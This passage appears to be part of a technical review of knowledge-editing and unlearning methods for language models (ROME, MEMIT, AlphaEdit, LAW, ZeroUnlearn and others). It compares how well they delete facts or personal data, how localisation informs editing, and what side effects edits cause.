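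| Update rule | Shift of common key (1, 0) | Shift of rare key (0, 1) | Output for edited key (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring C | −1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| ROME | −0.4 | −1.6 | (1, −1) |
| Projection with exact constraint | 0 | −2 | (1, −1) |
| MEMIT, one layer, C₀ = C | −0.22 | −0.89 | (1, −0.11) |
| Projection with AlphaEdit's penalty | 0 | −1 | (1, 0) |

Shifts are in the second coordinate.

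AlphaEdit's guarantee covers the sampled keys and any linear combination of them. This is a problem for deletion, because the model already knows the fact to be deleted, and that fact's key may be among the protected ones. In the example, the projection would reduce the key (1, 0) to zero, so the editor could not change its output. Real keys usually have some component in the free directions, but that component may be smaller for a well-documented fact than for a new one.

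Edits to real models also fall short of their targets. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B and found that about a third of the gap between the old state and the target state remained at the last edited layer. Part of the loss arose inside each layer, where the update was a compromise between making the edit and preserving other knowledge. The rest came from the layers above, which weakened the added vector and changed its direction. Scaling up all the updates made more edits succeed but did more damage to other facts. The paper's own method optimises the updates to all the edited layers together, based on the model's final answer, so the optimisation accounts for both losses.

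### Choosing a new answer for a deletion

These formulas are the same whatever the new answer is, so to delete something the editor only has to choose a different target when computing v∗ or zᵢ.

The simplest replacement is a wrong answer, since it requires no change to the method. But the model then confidently states a falsehood, and a false home address might belong to someone else. Using the end-of-text marker, which normally ends the model's output, avoids this. For example, an editor can make the model produce the marker right after "The mother tongue of David is".

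For personal data, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, use dummy values of the right type, such as "mail@domain.com" for an email address. They take the key from the last token of the training text that comes before the private detail, because they find that models tend to reproduce such details from memorised passages and not by connecting them to a person's name. Their method uses the same closed-form update as MEMIT but edits every layer. It estimates each layer's share from how closely the sum of feed-forward outputs up to that layer, xˡ, lines up with the final vector, xᴸ:

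share of layer l ∝ (xˡ · xᴸ) / ‖xᴸ‖²

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that the edit should replace a fact with a refusal, because a model that had never seen the fact ought to say that it doesn't know. They therefore treat "I don't know" as the empty answer. When they assigned stock refusals at random, the edited models tended to give misleading replies or replies that didn't mention what the user had asked about. So before the edit, they give the model instructions and a few examples and have it write a refusal for each question, such as "I have no information about where the Space Needle is."

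Refusals also allow a shortcut that isn't available when replacing facts, because many questions can share one refusal. Li and colleagues join several questions into one prompt and edit the model to answer it with a single "I don't know". This technique, which they call query merging, reduces the number of edits needed, which helps because ROME and MEMIT perform poorly after long sequences of edits. With query merging, both did better than the unlearning methods they were compared with. However, the merged prompt has its own key, so a question asked alone presumably gets the refusal because its key overlaps with the merged prompt's key. Such overlap could also make the model refuse questions that nobody meant to delete.

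An editor can also choose v∗ only to lower the probability of "Seattle", without specifying a new answer. The model must still continue the sentence, and if it remains fluent it will probably name another city.

### Washing out facts in bulk

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, also avoid specifying a new answer. They accept that a model may then guess, and suggest that later training could teach it to say that it does not know. They collected 332,036 facts from Wikipedia and set out to delete the 26,896 that GPT-2 XL could state.

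In principle, the layer's weight matrix W could be refitted to every key-value pair except the unwanted ones, but nobody has a list of the pairs that training stored. Using the layer's current outputs in place of the missing values doesn't help, because W already reproduces those outputs exactly, so the best fit leaves W unchanged.

Their method, LAW (Large Scale Washing), pushes the unwanted outputs away from their current positions. If K_w holds the keys of the unwanted facts and K the keys of ordinary text, LAW looks for the update that will

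maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

β limits how much the edit can disturb everything else. LAW edits several layers in turn, retesting the model before each one and skipping any facts it has already removed.

This objective rewards moving outputs further in any direction. An update and its exact opposite score the same, even if one weakens the old answer and the other strengthens it. For a single fact, the best solution has the same form as ROME's update, with r replaced by a vector that can point in any direction. With many facts, the total can also be high because a few outputs move far while others hardly move.

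The result depended heavily on where the search started. On one set of questions with β at 0.2, a search that began from random numbers left GPT-2 XL able to answer 88 per cent of the questions it had got right before. Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 0.1 per cent by starting from a MEMIT edit that made the end-of-text marker the new answer. That MEMIT edit alone left 4.6 per cent. In practice, LAW refines an ordinary deletion edit, and much of the forgetting comes from the new association that MEMIT writes.

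### Changing keys instead of values

All the methods so far change the layer's output matrix, which holds the values of individual neurons. An editor could instead change the neurons' keys so that the subject no longer activates them. ROME's algebra doesn't extend to these keys, because they come before the nonlinearity.

*Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of two ways to replace facts by gradient descent, training either the keys or the values. In GPT-J, both methods always produced the new answer when they edited one fact at a time. Changing keys did less damage to neighbouring facts, with a specificity score of 28.9 out of 100, compared with 6.0 for changing values. In GPT-2 XL, changing values had the higher specificity score, 68.3 compared with 66.2 for keys, but key edits carried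 over to rephrasings more often.

Qiu and colleagues concluded that changing how a model uses its knowledge may be better than changing the knowledge itself. Their results don't show that ROME edits the wrong matrix, because they trained values without anything like C to protect other keys. Changing keys also has a clear disadvantage for deletion, because the value that favours "Seattle" stays unchanged in the weights, and any input or later training that reactivates the neuron will restore its effect.

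### What remains of the old association

A deletion edit writes a new association but does not necessarily erase the old one. ROME replaces the layer's whole output for k∗ because r includes −Wk∗, which cancels the old value, but the cancellation is complete only for that key. If a rephrased prompt produces a slightly different key that gave the same output as k∗ before the edit, and the fraction in the side-effect formula is 0.6 for this key, the layer now outputs 60 per cent of the new value plus 40 per cent of the old one.

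MEMIT and AlphaEdit may keep part of the old value even for the edited key. The new value can also contain some of the old answer, since the editor optimises it only to make the refusal or dummy word likely.

The edit can also reveal something about the old fact, because the edited weights still depend on the old value. Since r contains −Wk∗, ROME subtracts a multiple of that value from the outputs for other keys. Anyone who can work out the added matrix can also subtract it to recover the old matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how ROME's rank-one structure can reveal which layer was edited.

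Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, try to make erasure part of the objective. If K_f holds the keys of the unwanted facts, M_f their old outputs and M_n the outputs that lead to an end-of-text marker, they minimise

‖M_fᵀW′K_f‖² + ‖W′K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W′K₀ − M₀‖²

The second and third terms, as before, write the new output and protect the sampled pairs K₀ and M₀. The first term is zero only when the new outputs are at right angles to the old ones. In the two-neuron example, the edited key originally gave (1, 1), and the projection with AlphaEdit's penalty changed this to (1, 0). The first term would penalise this new output because it still contains half of the old one.

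For small numbers of facts, Lin and colleagues guarantee the right angle by multiplying W by a matrix that removes the directions in M_f from the layer's output for every input. If the Space Needle's old value shared a direction with the values of other Seattle landmarks, those values lose it too, which may help explain why the method lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts. For larger sets, Lin and colleagues instead add an update to W and keep the first term as a penalty.

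They also plotted feed-forward outputs from one layer of Llama-3.2-3B in two dimensions. After MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the outputs for the deleted facts overlapped heavily with the originals, while those after ZeroUnlearn formed a separate cluster. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in these vectors, so the overlap doesn't prove that the old answer is still readable. The separate cluster is also limited evidence of removal, because the plot covers only one layer.

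## Does finding where a fact is stored help to remove it?

ROME edits the same layer for every fact, but one could instead run causal tracing on each fact and edit the layer where it finds the strongest effect. If tracing finds where facts are stored, and if edits work best where a fact is stored, then editing those layers should work better than editing others.

### Editing where the trace is strongest

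Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already knew. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built and that pairs each true answer with a false replacement. For each fact, Hase and colleagues traced the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

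tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the true answer. They also used ROME to write in the false answer at each of nine layers, and measured how far its probability rose towards certainty:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME and MEMIT still changed many facts whose strongest traces were at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range these methods edit.

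One weakness of the single-layer correlation is that tracing had very little variation to explain, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with rephrased prompts, with neighbouring facts, in GPT-2 XL, and with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five in place of ROME. Across all their editing methods and several versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to that.

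One of those versions was fact erasure, in which the editor lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Knowing a fact's location didn't help most with this version, although it ought to have, since erasure is the closest to deletion.

Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the residual stream is a sum, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. They don't dismiss tracing altogether, because it pointed Meng and colleagues to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens.

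Someone replacing a fact can find one layer that works well by trial and use it for every edit. Deletion is different because the old answer could remain in the weights. If layers 16 to 20 supply "Seattle" and an edit at layer 6 overrides them, the model gives the new answer, but the weights in layers 16 to 20 haven't changed. The scores in this study all measure the model's output, so they can't show whether editing where the fact is stored would make the old answer harder to recover.

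### Finding the neurons without isolating the memory

Causal tracing may just be a poor way to locate facts. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested localisation methods directly. They trained models to memorise new sentences, such as a definition of the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, while updating only a small random set of value vectors. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those vectors.

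The methods did far better than chance. The best of them, Hard Concrete, comes from research on shrinking networks and learns which neurons can be switched off without the model losing the sentence. When the sentence was in 1 per cent of the value vectors of Pythia-6.9B, the top 1 per cent of neurons ranked by Hard Concrete included 36.8 per cent of the right ones, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. A simpler method, which ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the output, found 7.9 per cent.

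The researchers then turned to passages that the models had memorised in their original training, whose true location nobody knows. They switched off the neurons that each method picked instead of retraining, because gradient-based training allows more freedom and can succeed even in the wrong place. Switching off the 0.5 per cent of Pythia-6.9B's neurons that Hard Concrete picked made the model forget 57.7 per cent of a passage's tokens on average. But all the methods struggled to erase one passage without harming the model's memory of others, because the neurons mattered to those passages too.

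This is a problem for any plan to remove a memory by locating it, because even a perfect list of the neurons a fact depends on would consist of shared neurons. Chang and colleagues studied long passages that a model recites nearly word for word, such as famous quotations and software licences, so single facts may behave differently. More encouragingly, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that removing the parameter vectors that encode a concept also removed knowledge associated with it and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. However, its benchmark consists of concepts for which the researchers had already located such a vector, and a concept without one would be harder to remove.

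### Unlearning with a perfect map

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether accurate knowledge of where a fact is stored would help to remove it. They began with three existing localisation methods, which they tested on OLMo2 (7 billion weights) and LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion). Both models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and a tenth of these formed the forget set. The researchers used each method to select 10 per cent of the value vectors, then ran unlearning on those vectors alone.

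Choosing a random 10 per cent worked better than any of the three methods. Lee and colleagues scored each run by plotting forgetting against retention throughout training and taking the area under the curve, so a higher score means a better trade-off. In OLMo2, the random choice scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542. The gap was much smaller in LLaMA, where the random choice scored 0.529 and the best method 0.525.

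That could still mean that the methods had picked the wrong vectors, so the next experiment planted the knowledge at a known location.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only. This is the model that perfect unlearning should give back.
2. They picked 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and trained the forget set into those vectors, with every other weight frozen.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on the vectors that held the forget set and once on an equal number of randomly chosen other vectors.

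Knowing the location made no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on both models with five random seeds each, and the smallest p-value in the comparison was 0.31. With so few seeds they could have missed a small benefit, but the area scores for the two locations differed by no more than 0.018 on average, and the wrong location sometimes did better.

They also considered whether the training signal was too indirect, since unlearning normally adjusts weights according to the model's final answer. To test this, they trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs it had given in step 1. Training the wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as training the right ones.

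This is possible because a feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons. Suppose that learning a fact added a vector δ to the value of neuron j. For a question x, the output then shifts by cⱼ(x)δ. An unlearning method that can change only neuron i can cancel the shift by subtracting a multiple of δ from that neuron's value:

cⱼ(x)δ − cᵢ(x) · [cⱼ(x)/cᵢ(x)] δ = 0

The layer now gives the same output for x as if it had never learned the fact, but neuron j still contains δ. The cancellation is also exact only when the ratio of cⱼ to cᵢ is the same as it was for x. If cⱼ is 0.5 and cᵢ is 1 for the original question, the method subtracts 0.5δ from neuron i. If a rephrased question gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, the output still contains 0.8δ − 0.3δ = 0.5δ. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so training can cancel the fact for many questions at once.

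Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing a fixed set of weights. Their evidence supports this well if "effective" refers to outputs. One of their measures, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest. This is a tougher test than asking once, but it still measures only what the model can be prompted to produce. Changing the wrong vectors might work by cancelling the effect of the right ones, in which case further training that disturbs the balance could bring the fact back. Changing the right vectors could instead undo the original learning. The output scores would be the same in both cases.

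The setup is also artificial, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary training updates every weight, and it is unclear whether their result holds for models trained that way.

### Layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to one kind of localisation. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They suspected that this favours the parts of the network that extract an attribute and put it into words. Editing those parts could stop the model from completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" while earlier layers still wrote "Seattle" into the residual stream, so the model might still choose it in a multiple-choice question. They therefore proposed training only the feed-forward layers that look up the fact.

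They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and most of their evidence concerns 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers chose the feed-forward layers in those ranges.

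This method needs a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have. For CounterFact, the researchers first identified the components that directly raised the probability of the right answer, and then the feed-forward layers that contributed most to the input of those components. In both cases they chose the layers by hand from the results. The choice was also coarse, since the lookup layers for one set of 16 CounterFact facts contained about 1.13 billion weights.

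The researchers used localised fine-tuning, not ROME. They trained the chosen weights by gradient descent to make the models give new answers or avoid the old ones, while penalising errors on other facts and on ordinary text. In one task they made the models forget that any basketball player plays basketball, then asked about the same players in the original format and in multiple-choice form. Attribution patching, in the table, is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

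| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice | Correct on other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

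Attribution patching is the clearest example of the danger. It appears to work perfectly on the original prompt, but in another format the model still gives the old answer three times out of four. The lookup layers did best, though training all the weights came fairly close. The random components might have done better with their own learning rate. The researchers tuned the rate separately for the lookup layers, for causal tracing and for all the weights, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random components.

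A score of 11 per cent also does not show that the information is gone. Random guessing among the four sports would give "basketball" about 25 per cent of the time. Every basketball player was in the forget set, so the model could have learned to avoid the word "basketball" without making its other answers less accurate.

A different task avoids that shortcut. Guo and colleagues took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give each one a wrong sport. Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also held up better than the others on multiple-choice questions.

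### What came back after retraining

Guo and colleagues ran the held-out relearning test on the same athletes. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes, then asked it about the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

This is a large gap, and it concerns recovery, which the studies by Hase and Lee and their colleagues didn't measure. But causal tracing is a weak baseline for judging the lookup layers. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe four other baselines as "competitive" on this test: training all the weights, all the feed-forward layers, random components or random feed-forward layers. None of these requires knowing where facts are stored. The result is therefore better evidence that causal tracing can pick a bad place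 to edit than that finding the lookup layers leads to a much better one.

The figure of 20 per cent is also hard to interpret. If it is plain accuracy on the held-out athletes, it is below the roughly 33 per cent expected from guessing among three sports, presumably because the model still gave the false sports it had learned during the edit. A persistent false answer is useful to a developer who wants to keep the old one from returning, but it doesn't establish that the weights no longer store the old answer.

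The relearning test distinguished the methods only on this task. When the edit covered every player of one sport, all the models recovered completely, but that test was invalid because learning the true sport of half the players reveals the sport of the rest. On CounterFact, the models regained no more than 7 per cent with any method, so the test couldn't show a difference between the methods.

Probes gave some further support for editing the lookup layers. A probe on the early layers could still recover nearly every athlete's original sport after edits guided by causal tracing, and it recovered the sport least often after edits to the lookup layers. This is partly because causal tracing had picked mostly later layers in Gemma-7B, and editing a later layer can't change an earlier layer's output. In Gemma-2-9B, training all the weights did about as well as training the lookup layers.

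The studies by Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In the first, the choice of layer mattered a great deal, and mapping each fact separately added almost nothing. In the second, the useful choice was again a block of early layers shared by a whole set of facts. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit already edit layers in or near that region in many models. But Guo and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their study doesn't establish whether these methods' closed-form updates would resist relearning there.

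### Personal data in known weights

All the maps so far, apart from the planted ones, have a circularity problem. If one attribution method defines where a fact is stored, a second method can show only whether it agrees with the first. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LACUNA* by choosing where the information would be stored before training the model on it.

The researchers continued training two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on ordinary text mixed with the details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. When the model trained on text about someone in group 1, they set the gradient to zero outside group 1's mask, so only the weights in that mask could change. Ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget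 set and three the retain set, with 100 profiles in each for every type of detail tested: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. With masks of 1 and 2 per cent, the models failed to memorise enough.

To measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, the researchers gave each weight a score sᵢ. In the simplest version, the score is the size of the change. Other versions ask whether the change reverses what the weight learned, or compare it with the change in a control model. The localisation score is then

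AUC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ), for a random weight i inside the forget mask and a random weight j outside it

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of pairs, each with one weight inside the mask and one outside, in which the inside weight changes more. For example, if two weights inside the mask change by 5 and 1, and two outside change by 3 and 0, the inside weight changes more in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask gets 0.5, and perfect targeting gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues calculated several versions of the AUC for each method and reported the highest.

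On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a leading unlearning method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both choose where to make changes, scored 0.500. OracleGrad, which received the true mask and could change only the weights inside it, scored 0.915. That restriction guarantees a high score, but not OracleGrad's other results. After OracleGrad, the model reproduced 1.6 per cent of the tokens in the addresses it was meant to forget, compared with 17.7 per cent after SimNPO. In the larger model, SimNPO cut accuracy on a broad test of knowledge by 28.8 percentage points, and OracleGrad cut it by 1.5.

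AlphaEdit did badly when judged by the model's outputs. The smaller model still reproduced 63.2 per cent of the tokens it should have forgotten, and only 58.8 per cent of those it should have kept. The researchers found that AlphaEdit couldn't separate the two sets when the questions had the same format, because those questions produced overlapping activity in the model. AlphaEdit's projection is meant to control this interference between keys.

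AlphaEdit's AUC is less informative. The method changes whole output matrices in layers 4 to 8, and its updates are sums of columns multiplied by rows, which alter nearly every entry of a matrix. A mask of weights scattered at random within the matrix has no such pattern, so this kind of editor could hardly score above 0.5 even if it found the right key.

### Does precision explain the lower leakage?

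Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the deleted details. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on details of other invented people, which the model had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. As in the held-out relearning test, this training data didn't contain the deleted details. They then questioned each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once.

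Much of the email data resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex were used to remove it. SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. The researchers take this as encouraging evidence that precise targeting erases information, while other methods only obscure it.

Other results weaken that inference. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its AUC was again only about 0.515. An almost random pattern of changes shouldn't do equally well on two of the four types of detail if changing the right weights were what prevented leakage. The larger model also leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, which had an AUC of 0.500.

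The comparison also changes several things at once, because the oracle and SimNPO use different training objectives, settings and weights. Boglioni and colleagues don't report results for the oracle's objective on an equally large set of random weights outside the mask. Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, and the advantage of the true location disappeared. They measured outputs rather than resurfacing, so the two studies don't contradict each other. If unlearning in the wrong place works by cancellation, one would expect both Lee's result on outputs and the oracle's advantage under attack. Applying the held-out relearning test to both of Lee's conditions would show whether this is right.

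Two other features of the design favour the oracle. The forget and retain sets are stored in separate weights, so an update inside the forget mask can't directly overwrite what the model learned from the retain set. Chang and colleagues found no such separation among memorised passages in ordinary models. The two sets also always contain different types of detail, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep, because some methods did poorly when both sets had the same type. Any of the methods could therefore have succeeded partly by suppressing email addresses in general.

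The masks consist of individual weights scattered at random through the attention and feed-forward layers, so they don't correspond to feed-forward memories or to any particular neuron, key or layer. The experiment can show how much it helps to know which weights hold some information, but not that ordinary training puts facts into units an editor could find. Boglioni and colleagues themselves say that memories in standard models may not be very localised.

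### Maps that go out of date

A map describes the model as it was when someone drew it, and any later training may make it wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this happening in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They repeatedly identified each task's circuit, the set of components and connections that matter most to the model's answers, while they fine-tuned the model. They measured movement by adding up, over all connections, how much each one's effect on the output had changed:

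circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect before − effect after|

The circuits moved even when the model already answered every training example correctly. Attention components generally moved much more than feed-forward ones. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the distances were 1.20 for attention and 0.41 for feed-forward layers, in the paper's units. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the distances were 1.65 and 0.84.

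This affects methods that find the important components, freeze the rest and then train. On arithmetic, training 800 located components worked no better than training 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices, although both worked better than training every component. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the model would have come to rely on other components during training, but those were frozen because the map had not marked them as important.

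The same argument is weaker for facts. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology, its error rate on the unwanted questions was 73.6 per cent with located components, 71.6 per cent with random ones and 68.5 per cent with all of them. Accuracy on a general science test was 45.7, 44.1 and 46.7 per cent respectively. Located components therefore did about two percentage points better than random ones on both measures. Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on such tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", because it depends on feed-forward circuits happening to move slowly. But that slow movement is a good reason to trust the map for longer when deleting facts from feed-forward layers. ROME also computes its update in one step, so the map cannot become outdated during a single edit, though it might over a long series of edits or after fine-tuning between edits.

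They also fine-tuned a model without restrictions, located the circuit in the fine-tuned version, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This worked better on arithmetic than training the components located in the original model. To delete a fact this way, a developer would have to unlearn it once, find which components had come to matter, and then start again from the original model. That is worthwhile only if the second attempt does much less damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

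## How far an edit reaches: neighbours, rephrasings and implied facts

An edit changes a matrix that every prompt uses, so it can affect facts that nobody meant to change. With ROME, how much of an edit reaches another prompt depends on the overlap between that prompt's key and the edited key.

Suppose a developer deletes the Space Needle's location by making the model refuse to give it. The refusal will also partly affect questions about Pike Place Market if the market's key is similar. A rephrased question about the Space Needle should produce a refusal too, because the key at the end of "Space Needle" should be much the same. Completing the prompt "The best-known tower in Seattle is the" would also reveal the deleted fact, but the prompt's subject is Seattle. Meng and colleagues take the key from the subject's last token, so this prompt uses the key for "Seattle", and the model may well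 still answer "Space Needle".

Researchers have tested the first two predictions by measuring keys. The third is an inference from the formula, because the main studies of implied facts record the model's answers but not its keys.

### Overlap between real keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed this share for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in every layer of 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some pairs with a large overlap. Larger models in the same family had fewer such pairs, so editing one subject in a larger model should affect other subjects less.

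For the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident writer Vladimir Bukovsky, the overlap in the first layer was above 0.95 in four models and reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues report that if an edit to that layer changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model would also give French as Bukovsky's. The first layer has had little chance to combine a token with the words before it, so its keys may match mainly because the last tokens do. The two surnames end in the same characters, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which also had an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues think such pairs overlap because the subjects are related. ROME normally edits later layers, where the vector at the last token contains more information about the whole name.

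Keys can also overlap because their subjects are related in meaning. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects in LLaMA-2. The nearest match for "Michael Jordan" was at the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists, and the nearest for "BMW Z3" was at "The Toyota Celica". An edit to Jordan's key would therefore affect a passage about another basketball player. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes most unwanted side effects to correlations between a model's internal vectors.

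### What the neighbourhood score misses

The usual test for this kind of damage is the neighbourhood score. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the tester asks where the Louvre is. The Louvre counts as unharmed if

P(Paris | "The Louvre is located in") > P(New York | "The Louvre is located in")

The score is the percentage of neighbours that pass. The test compares only two answers, so a neighbour can pass even if the probability of "Paris" has fallen sharply or the model now gives "London" a higher probability. The test would be just as lenient for a deletion, where the true answer would only have to be more probable than the refusal.

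The prompts also leave out the subject of the edit. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, added two tests that include it. In the first, they put the edited sentence before the question about the neighbour, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". In the second, they asked about another property of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour. They edited 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The table shows how often the true answer was more probable than the edit's new answer.

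| Model | Neighbour alone | Neighbour after the edited sentence | Other properties of the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| After ROME | 79.5% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| After MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |

The edits did almost no harm by the standard score. The average probability of the neighbours' true answers also fell only from 6.2 to 6.0 per cent after ROME, so the two-answer comparison missed little damage in this case. The damage appeared only when the prompt mentioned the edited subject. The false sentence caused errors in the original model too, but the edited model scored half as much on that test.

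Every question about the tower uses the same key, so editing one property can also change the model's answers about others. The model may even say that the tower's colour is New York. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a second edit to the same subject interferes with the first because both use the same key.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, also found that editing one fact about a subject can damage others. After ROME changed a fact such as the language in which Shakespeare wrote, the probability that GPT-J would recall another fact about the same subject, such as *Hamlet* being his notable work, fell by 81 per cent on average. Fine-tuning a single layer caused a 90 per cent fall, so the problem isn't limited to editors that use a subject's key.

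### Attention drawn to the edited subject

The edited model places the Louvre in New York only when the Eiffel Tower appears earlier in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trace this failure to attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). After the edit, some heads at the end of the prompt focus too much on the edited subject's last token and copy its new attribute into the answer. Key overlap doesn't explain the failure, because the words "The Louvre Museum" are the same with or without the Eiffel Tower, and the edit did little harm when the Louvre appeared alone.

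They first measured how much each edit changed the attention weights. Larger changes correlated with a higher probability of the wrong answer (0.49 for neighbours and 0.62 for other properties). They then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle and upper layers. This cut the probability of the edit's new answer by 54 per cent in one test and 90 per cent in the other. The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because it changes the attention weights and leaves the edited matrix unchanged.

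Their remedy adds a penalty while the editor computes the new value. The penalty limits attention growth in the heads whose attention to the subject would otherwise increase most. Across five models and five editing methods, the remedy raised scores on the two tests by up to 131 and 296 per cent respectively, with little loss of edit success.

A deletion could have a similar side effect. If attention is drawn to a value that produces "I don't know", the model might refuse to answer questions on other topics in any conversation that mentions the Space Needle. The experiments inserted new answers rather than refusals, so they don't show how often this would happen.

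### Hundreds of edits

A developer who receives regular deletion requests will edit the same model many times. Hu and colleagues show that after n ROME edits, the output for some other key has shifted by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to the output for its own key, and pᵢ is the share of that change that reaches the other key. Small overlaps can therefore add up to serious damage. The earliest edits are the most exposed to this damage because more edits come after them.

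In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used ROME to make successive edits to GPT-J, drawing on four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits in which no subject appeared twice. Nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model gradually lost earlier edits. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model collapsed. It lost almost all the earlier edits, new ones began to fail, and it could no longer do ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. MEMIT also caused a gradual decline followed by a collapse.

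The sum of small overlaps explains the gradual phase but not the collapse, which was traced to a single "disabling edit". On average, such edits left the layer's weights about 400 times further from their original values than normal edits did. Performance on ordinary tasks also declined slowly before the collapse, while ROME was still inserting new facts successfully. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also found damage to general abilities and proposed a regularised editor, RECT, to limit it.

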